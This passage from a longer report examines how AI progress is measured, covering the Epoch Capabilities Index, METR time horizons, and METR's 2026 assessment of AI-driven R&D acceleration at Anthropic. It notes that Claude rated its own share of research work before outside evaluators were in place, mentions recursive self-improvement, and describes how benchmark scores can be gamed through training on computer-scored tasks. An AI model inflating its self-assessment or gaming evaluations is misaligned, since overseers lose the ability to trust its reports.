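Benchmarks test the models themselves, so their results do not depend on what researchers remember or who answers a survey. However, Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. New, harder benchmarks can fail to distinguish between weaker models. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. To follow progress over several years, researchers have to combine many benchmarks or find a measure of difficulty with no upper limit.

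### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI took the first route and built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. Its basic formula is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the task. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The ECI applies the formula to whole benchmarks, so P is a model's average score on a benchmark rather than its chance of answering a single question correctly.

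Suppose two benchmarks both have a = 0.2, and their difficulties are 130 and 150.

| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

Each model in the table is 10 points better than the one above it. The last 10-point gain raises the score by less than two percentage points on the easier benchmark and by 38 on the harder one, so anyone who looked only at the easier benchmark would think progress had stopped.

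Epoch AI has only the scores and must estimate everything else from them. If a model gets 88 percent on one benchmark and 12 percent on the other, and a is 0.2 for both, the second must be 20 points harder. Epoch AI can then place a new model tested only on the harder benchmark on the same scale as an old one tested only on the easier benchmark. For the first version of the method, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of all possible pairs of models and benchmarks. A program chose the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduced those scores. The calculation did not use release dates, so the result does not depend on assuming that ability rises steadily or that its pace changes.

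Higher discrimination also makes a benchmark's curve steeper, which Epoch AI notes suggests that the benchmark will saturate quickly. A model needs 20 more points of ability to raise its score from 12 to 88 percent when a = 0.2, but only 10 when a = 0.4. The best models of 2025 gained 10 points in less than nine months.

The scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A 20-point difference equals the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which came out 14 months later.

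A single number also leaves out a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall ability, and worse on one that involves images. Still, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71 percent of the variation on average.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Its suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, the human times come from hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, and relies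 largely on expert estimates where it has no reliable human times.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits the curve

P = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time for the task. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and β as the discrimination. At t = h the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the time horizon. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the curve gives an 80 percent chance on tasks of about 1.2 hours and a 30 percent chance on tasks of 48 hours.

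The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take the hired professionals, not by how long a model can work unattended. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The professionals start without background knowledge of the project, so someone familiar with it might need much less than two hours for a two-hour task.

### Trouble at the long end

Time horizon estimates become unreliable as they approach the length of the longest tasks in the test suite. On May 8, 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time. According to METR (2026), only 31 tasks in that suite took eight hours or more, twice as many as before. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the estimated time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to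 20 hours 25 minutes.

Small choices in the analysis matter too, as METR (2026) showed in March with Claude Opus 4.6. The standard method gave the model a horizon of about 12 hours, but excluding publicly available tasks cut this to 7 hours 11 minutes. Changing the scores so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes also lowered its horizon, to 9 hours, even though its record was now strictly better. This happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50 percent success at a longer task length.

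METR released a new version of its task suite in November, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old suite. Relaying a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months.

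The doubling time is easier to measure than any single horizon. If METR overestimated the length of every task by the same factor, all horizons would be too long, but the ratio between two models' horizons would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

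An error that affects only the long tasks would be more serious. METR (2026) acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so systematic mistakes in estimating their length could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 18.7 to 289 minutes, doubling every 4.3 months. If the longest tasks take people half as long as METR estimated, and Opus 4.5's horizon is therefore half as long, the doubling time becomes 5.8 months and most of the speed-up disappears.

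### The claimed changes of pace

Both measures appear to have sped up in 2024.

| Measure | Slower rate | Faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| Record ECI score | 8.3 points a year, December 2021 to April 2024 | 15.5 points a year, April 2024 to December 2025 |
| Time horizon | Doubling about every 7 months, 2019 to early 2025 | Doubling about every 4 months, from 2024 |

The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, 8-fold if every four months, and 10-fold if every 3.6 months. The seven-month average already includes the start of the faster period, so comparing against it somewhat understates the acceleration. News stories in November 2026 obscured the acceleration further. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the four-month figure to METR's original chart, which makes 3.6 months look like almost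 no change.

Epoch AI estimated the ECI rates by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet, and April 8, 2024 gave the best fit. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the one-line and two-line fits using two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. Across 2,000 random resamples of the data, two lines scored better 90 percent of the time on one criterion and about 80 percent on the other. The size of the change is much less certain, with a 90 percent interval for the speed-up of 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

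Tests of this kind can also detect accelerations that did not happen. Ho and colleagues ran a similar search for a break on simulated data in which progress was steady, and it found an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. The speed-up they found in the real data was just short of the twofold threshold they had set. They recommended using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. Epoch AI also noted that it had compared the bent line only with a straight one, so a smooth curve could fit better.

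### Epoch AI's test of April 2026

Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 with a more demanding test that used four measures of capability. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was a mathematics index, which applied the item response formula to individual questions from several competitions and benchmarks. The fourth came from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools.

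Eight curves competed to describe each measure.

| Curve | Assumption about the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | It never changes |
| Separate lines | Reasoning models have one rate and other models another, with a possible jump between them |
| Straight or bent line | It changes once or not at all, whichever fits better |
| Logarithmic bend | It rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount each year |
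| Power law | It rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | It heads toward infinity at a fixed date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early data, used it to predict the next six months, and recorded the errors. It then added one more observation and repeated this until the data ran out. A curve with many parameters can fit noise in past data, but this usually makes its predictions worse, so the method does not automatically favor complicated curves. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways and left out observations in turn to see whether a different curve predicted best.

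A straight line fit worse than the alternatives on three of the four measures. Two separate lines described those three best overall, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and a rate two to three times as fast afterward. Several other upward-bending curves predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The result is strong evidence against a constant pace since 2023, but much weaker evidence about whether the pace changed once or kept rising.

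Testing predictions on unseen data still leaves some advantage of hindsight. Epoch AI included a curve built around reasoning models, which everyone in the field knew by April 2026 had been important. The test checked whether the numbers in that curve would have predicted well, but nobody in early 2024 would have known to draw it.

WeirdML was the exception, where a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models for work under such tight limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. WeirdML may therefore be a real exception, or the change may have been too hard to detect.

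In a follow-up using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI put the gain at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The top score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June. Epoch AI's trend line gave a score of about 168.6 for late November, with a 90 percent range from 165 to 174.7, so the November record of 174 in Globaia's copy of the index was high but within the range. However, updates to the index also change old scores, and the record for March 2023 fell from 126 to 122 between the two versions. Part of the apparent gain over the trend line may therefore come from an update that spread the scores further apart.

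### Whether reasoning models explain the change

The dates seem to count against the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration. OpenAI released the first ones on September 12, 2024, five months after the break that Epoch AI found. The 90 percent interval for the break also ends before the release, on August 19.

The method may have caused the mismatch. It fits two lines that have to meet, so it cannot show a sudden jump, and a jump in September 2024 would shift the best-fitting bend to an earlier date. Epoch AI's September 2026 lines do not have to meet. They show reasoning models starting about 4.7 points above the others, and the two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backward. A jump in September 2024 followed by faster growth should therefore produce an estimated bend at about the date found, April 2024.

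A bigger difficulty is that progress also sped up among models without reasoning. In Epoch AI's table, the record for such models rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. It then rose by 10 points in less than 11 months, ending with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The average of 6 points a year hides this change. Some of those later models may have benefited from the same new training methods, which would blur the line between the two groups.

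The groups also overlap for less than six months, because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Outside that period, the comparison is mostly between earlier and later models, so any difference could be due to something else that changed around the same time.

Epoch AI acknowledges that several things changed within a few months. Companies gave models more computing power while they answered, trained them more with reinforcement learning, and had them write out their reasoning. A test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that written reasoning is only part of the explanation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model still had a time horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers had earlier predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The underlying model had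 also improved, though reinforcement learning could have contributed to that too. The term "reasoning models" is best understood as covering all of these changes.

### Gains in mathematics and programming

All three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI acknowledged that the acceleration might therefore be less general than it appears from its headline numbers. Reinforcement learning could explain the pattern, because a computer can automatically check whether a proof or a program is correct and reward the model for it, but cannot easily do the same for the choice of a research question.

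METR's November update included some tasks of the second sort. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show low ability on one date. Models could still be improving quickly at such work, and measuring the rate would require repeated tests.

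METR applied its method to several other fields and found similar exponential trends, although horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The similar growth rates weaken the objection, but they do not show that those fields also sped up in 2024.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam used ECI scores to estimate the length of task that a model should complete 80 percent of the time, and the estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and part of the gap comes from how Naam converted ECI scores into task lengths. Even so, the slower growth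 is more troubling than the size of the gap, because a constant gap would not affect the growth rate.

### Units of ability and shared errors

The size of an acceleration also depends on the units, which come from the statistical model. Epoch AI assumes that scores follow a particular S-shaped curve, and a different curve would space the AI models differently. METR assumes that going from 3 to 30 minutes of human time is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases.

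*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested METR's assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks of 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Difficulty rose steadily with length above 30 minutes. The step from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

This correction probably strengthens the case for acceleration. The best models were on the easy stretch from March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, until late 2024. Even so, their horizon doubled only about every eight months until the middle of 2024. The fast growth of 2025 came on the harder stretch, so the earlier progress would look even slower by comparison if tasks were measured by their difficulty for AI instead of by human time.

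Lewis's suspicion that the two indices share a flaw is harder to answer. The three measures that sped up are not independent, because FrontierMath and a set of mock competition problems feed into both the ECI and the mathematics index. METR's tasks are separate, but a computer scores them too, and METR points out that companies can turn anything a computer can score into training material. If they began doing this on a large scale in 2024, models would improve faster on all of these measures than in ordinary use.

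The samples behind the time horizon were also small. *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons lay in 2025. The topics of the tasks were public, so a company could have improved its result by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks were contrived and that the people who set the human times were few and unrepresentative. A poor choice of people would mostly shift all the horizons together, but having too few tasks at the lengths that mattered in 2025 could distort the trend itself.

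Company revenue is one check that doesn't rely on test questions. Todd found that revenue growth sped up in 2025, after progress on the benchmarks did. Revenue also depends on many other things, and the timing is only weak evidence, but the faster growth would be surprising if the models had improved only at tests.

### A single step or a lasting change

A sudden improvement can look like a faster trend if it falls near the middle of the data. Suppose models gain 6 points a year, jump by 10 points once, and then go back to gaining 6 a year. A straight line drawn from shortly before the jump to a year after it would be much too steep, and a forecast based on it would overestimate later scores.

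Epoch AI's separate lines for models with and without reasoning can distinguish a one-time jump from faster growth, because they allow both a jump and a new slope. Extended to June 2026, the line for models without reasoning reaches 143.7, about 18 points below the line for reasoning models. The initial jump accounts for 4.7 of those points, or about a quarter. The other 13.5 or so built up over the following 21 months through faster growth.

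Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, makes a version of the objection that allows for several years of faster growth. He thinks companies may have been expanding expensive training methods from a very low starting point, which they can do only for a while. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 101 to 110. Doing it again raises the total to 200, and a third time to 1,100. Each step takes ten times as much additional computing power as the one before, so progress should eventually slow.

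No slowdown was visible by the middle of 2026. The record for reasoning models rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. These nearly identical rates are also evidence against continuing acceleration on this index over those 21 months. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own version of the index did speed up, by a factor of 1.9 after October 2025. Popst's argument remains plausible as a forecast, since nobody outside the companies knows how close they are to the expensive part of the expansion.

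### What the benchmarks can show about 2020

The ECI cannot be used to compare the years before and after 2020. Epoch AI tried to extend it backward but found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020, so the longest version begins in December 2021. The September 2026 analysis starts with GPT-4 in March 2023.

The starting date matters a great deal because the year after GPT-4 was unusually slow. In the longer version, the record rose from 109 in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4, or about 13 points a year. It then gained only 1.5 points in the 13 months to April 2024. The "slower rate" of 8.3 points a year averages a fast period and a near standstill, and the later rate of 15.5 is not far above the pace of 2022. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the interval for the model that held the record in December 2021 runs from 89 to 116. Still, AI progress may have already been fast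 in 2022, paused after GPT-4, and then resumed at a somewhat higher speed.

METR's horizons go back further. Epoch AI lists METR's original estimates, from which it is possible to calculate a doubling time between well-known models.

| From | To | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, November 2019 (2 seconds) | GPT-3, May 2020 (9 seconds) | 3.6 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 (9 seconds) | GPT-4, March 2023 (5.4 minutes) | 6.5 |
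| GPT-4, March 2023 (5.4 minutes) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (18.7 minutes) | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (18.7 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (4 hours 49 minutes) | 4.3 |

Growth since mid-2024 was faster than in either of the two previous periods, including the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This is better evidence than the ECI that the recent pace is faster than that of the early 2020s, not just faster than one slow year. But each row depends on only two models, and the intervals around them are wide.

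The first row is close to meaningless, although it looks as fast as 2025. METR says the long-run trend is the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. But the doubling time between GPT-2 and GPT-3 would be 1.6 months if it was half a second and 4.3 months if it was three. With so few models from those years, and such short tasks, neither index can establish whether progress sped up or slowed down around 2020.

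## The measured speed-up inside Anthropic in 2026

Public benchmarks mostly measure released models, so they show only after a delay how fast a company is developing its next ones. In 2026 Anthropic published several measurements of its own research and development (R&D), and from August to October it let METR examine its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Several of the company's own figures are far larger because they measure how much work gets done at Anthropic, rather than how much better the next model is.

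### What Anthropic counted

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure had stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025.

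Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but no one at Anthropic would have spent four years on them, so they did not save the company four years of work.

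In March 2026, the month before it announced Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as with no AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the exact question was, how long people spent answering it, and whether Anthropic itself thought the survey meant much.

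Even accurate answers to the poll would not measure a change of pace, because it compared Mythos Preview with no AI rather than with the AI of a year earlier. If a researcher got twice as much done with the tools of 2025 as with no AI, and four times as much with Mythos Preview, her answer would be fourfold, but her output would have only doubled in that year.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its R&D is led by AI. It covers 378 kinds of task, and the share led by Claude, under human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution. The company planned to embed outside evaluators to monitor such measurements, but it published the first results before they were in place.

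Going from 1 to 26 percent in five months is very fast, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) But the index measures who leads the work, not how quickly it gets done. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would take 74 percent of the old time, a speed-up of only 1.35-fold. The real effect could be smaller, because Claude needs time for its share, or larger, because it also helps with tasks that people lead.

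Anthropic gives each new Claude release the same kind of exercise, in which it must speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible without failing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These results are good evidence of rapid improvement at one well-defined job, though Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and does not carry over to real training runs.

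Progress in judgment was slower and harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 cases in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. With 129 cases, a difference of 13 points is only about two standard errors if the two results are independent. The test also favored the models because the researcher had gone wrong in every case. In a separate set of 127 cases in which the researcher had chosen well, the Claude judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

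### Why activity and self-assessment mislead

A 2025 METR experiment is the best-known reason to distrust polls like Anthropic's. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on real tasks from their own projects and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took about 20 percent longer with AI, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), but afterward they believed it had cut their time by about 20 percent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 120 with it but felt like 80, so they overestimated their speed by about half.

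If Anthropic's researchers made an error of the same size, their actual gain would be about 2.7-fold (4/1.5) rather than fourfold. There is no strong reason to expect the same error, because the experiment used early-2025 tools and a different group of people. But the experiment does show that skilled programmers can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all.

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but concluded by February 2026 that the data were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers gained the most from it, the experiment would have underestimated the benefit. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026)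 suggests that newer models probably speed developers up. The size of the effect remains unclear, and the slowdown of early 2025 is no longer a good guide to the effect of current tools.

Counts of coding activity don't depend on memory, but they can overstate gains in output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as it would have without AI.

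Programmers may be writing longer code, polishing more, or starting projects they never finish. Finished work also has to pass through steps that AI has sped up less. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code, and that employees now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

Activity still contains some information about output. METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, summarizes an argument by Thomas Kwa that under standard economic assumptions, merging eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The answer depends on how important code is to research. In one simple model of this kind,

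output = C^a × W^(1−a)

where C is the amount of code, W is all other work, and a is the weight of code. If C rises eightfold and W stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^a. That is 2.0 if a is one third and 1.7 if a is one quarter. The rises that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, 2.8-fold in activity and 1.3-fold in releases, correspond to a weight of about one quarter. A gain of roughly twofold is therefore believable, but someone who looked only at the code could not say which side of two it falls on.

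### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The assessors could see results for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

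The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
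| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making about as much progress in one year as in the two years before it. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 excludes a constant pace, but it reflects only the uncertainty within one way of analyzing the data. Other reasonable choices produce a wider range, whose lower end, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration.

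METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. In that case, 1.4 is probably closer to the truth than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Other companies' scores would then exaggerate what their models could do. Those companies held many of the earlier records, so including them would make the earlier pace look too fast, and 1.4 would be too low. The public data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

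The overall judgment of about a twofold speed-up covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those that a computer or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that it could be overstating the acceleration if messier work has not sped up as much, and also mentions disagreements within METR's team. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most but not all of the METR staff involved judged that the pace had roughly doubled.

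METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, which fits Kaplan's later statement that algorithmic progress had dominated. Its estimate of how much AI itself contributed is much less certain. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, and thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025.

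If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the extra progress, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. With the same 80 percent share, AI's own effect would be about 1.2-fold if the true acceleration is 1.3-fold, and 2.6-fold if it is threefold. The estimate of AI's effect is therefore uncertain because both the total acceleration and the 80 percent share are uncertain.

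### How large a speed-up of people would double progress

A calculation by Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, helps explain the gap between Anthropic's indicators and METR's twofold estimate. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, and better algorithms require both researchers and computing power for experiments. AI that speeds up researchers affects only one input to better algorithms, which are only one source of progress, so its effect shrinks at each step.

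Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally. In that case, if AI makes researchers L times as productive, algorithms improve √L times as fast. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithms supply 54 percent of normal progress and compute the other 46 percent, so the overall pace becomes 0.46 + 0.54 × √L times the old one.

| Researchers' productivity | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
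|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.3 times |

On these assumptions, the fourfold gain in Anthropic's March poll would raise the pace of progress by only about half, and doubling the pace would take an eightfold gain. Cotra estimates that doubling it would take a four- to ninefold gain, but raises this to about tenfold because a team that finds improvements faster for several months also uses up the easy ones sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the company's latest internal models.

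Cotra finds the agreement between ten and twelve surprisingly good. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the staff's figure is another self-assessment and hers depends on two assumed weights. If algorithms supply more than 54 percent of progress at Anthropic, as Kaplan's statement suggests, a smaller gain in productivity would be enough. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. Using METR's 80 percent instead lowers the required gain from about eightfold to about sixfold.

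### The redacted evidence

Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

Some of the redactions cover the most contested points. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR publicly concluded that it saw none that would prevent further acceleration. Readers can check the 1.9 figure against a chart of scores, but they have to take the 80 percent figure and the absence of bottlenecks on trust.

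Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it was free to share publicly. That may be right, since the redacted material includes what METR found most informative. But METR also says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The full report would probably give readers more reasons to believe in the acceleration without making its size much more certain. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report from Anthropic.

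### METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also describes its pace in risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed two of them and found weaknesses in both. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. It relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that it had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

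METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Much of the relevant material was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration among the evidence behind the report.

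The second dispute was over the size of the speed-up. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version of the report that was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the company might plausibly have passed two overall. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

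The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, but it is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

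In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it had already done so. Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate its speed-up. Investors tend to like fast progress, but a company that has called for a slowdown may not want to report that it has doubled its speed. METR had neither motive, so its estimate is more credible than Anthropic's, despite the redactions.

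### A jump or a faster trend

Anthropic had noticed a break in its trend before METR arrived, but its estimate of the break's size depended heavily on where it placed the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two of Anthropic's estimates from the spring of 2026. With the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

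Mythos Preview accounted for most of the difference. It scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and a gain of that size took about six months at the old rate. If the faster period starts just before such a jump, the new trend mostly reflects the jump itself. The score of Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, supports the idea of a jump. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the old trend line, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it.

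A jump does not necessarily mean that research became faster. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so the company may have gained the extra points from a one-time increase in model size. Mowshowitz, who was always skeptical of this explanation, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's chart rule out this explanation because they continue to rise along the steeper line.

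A simple calculation supports this. A year of progress at the old rate of about 15 points, plus the jump of 5.8 points, gives roughly 21 points, but METR's trend line since October 2025 rises by about 29. Something other than the jump must have supplied the remaining 8 points or so, unless the latest unreleased models also benefited from an increase in size.

The two explanations can be combined. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. Under that fit, progress still accelerated, but by less than 1.9-fold. The chart has few points, and dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models are early versions of public ones because their dates match. If so, those two points add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

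### Whether Anthropic was catching up

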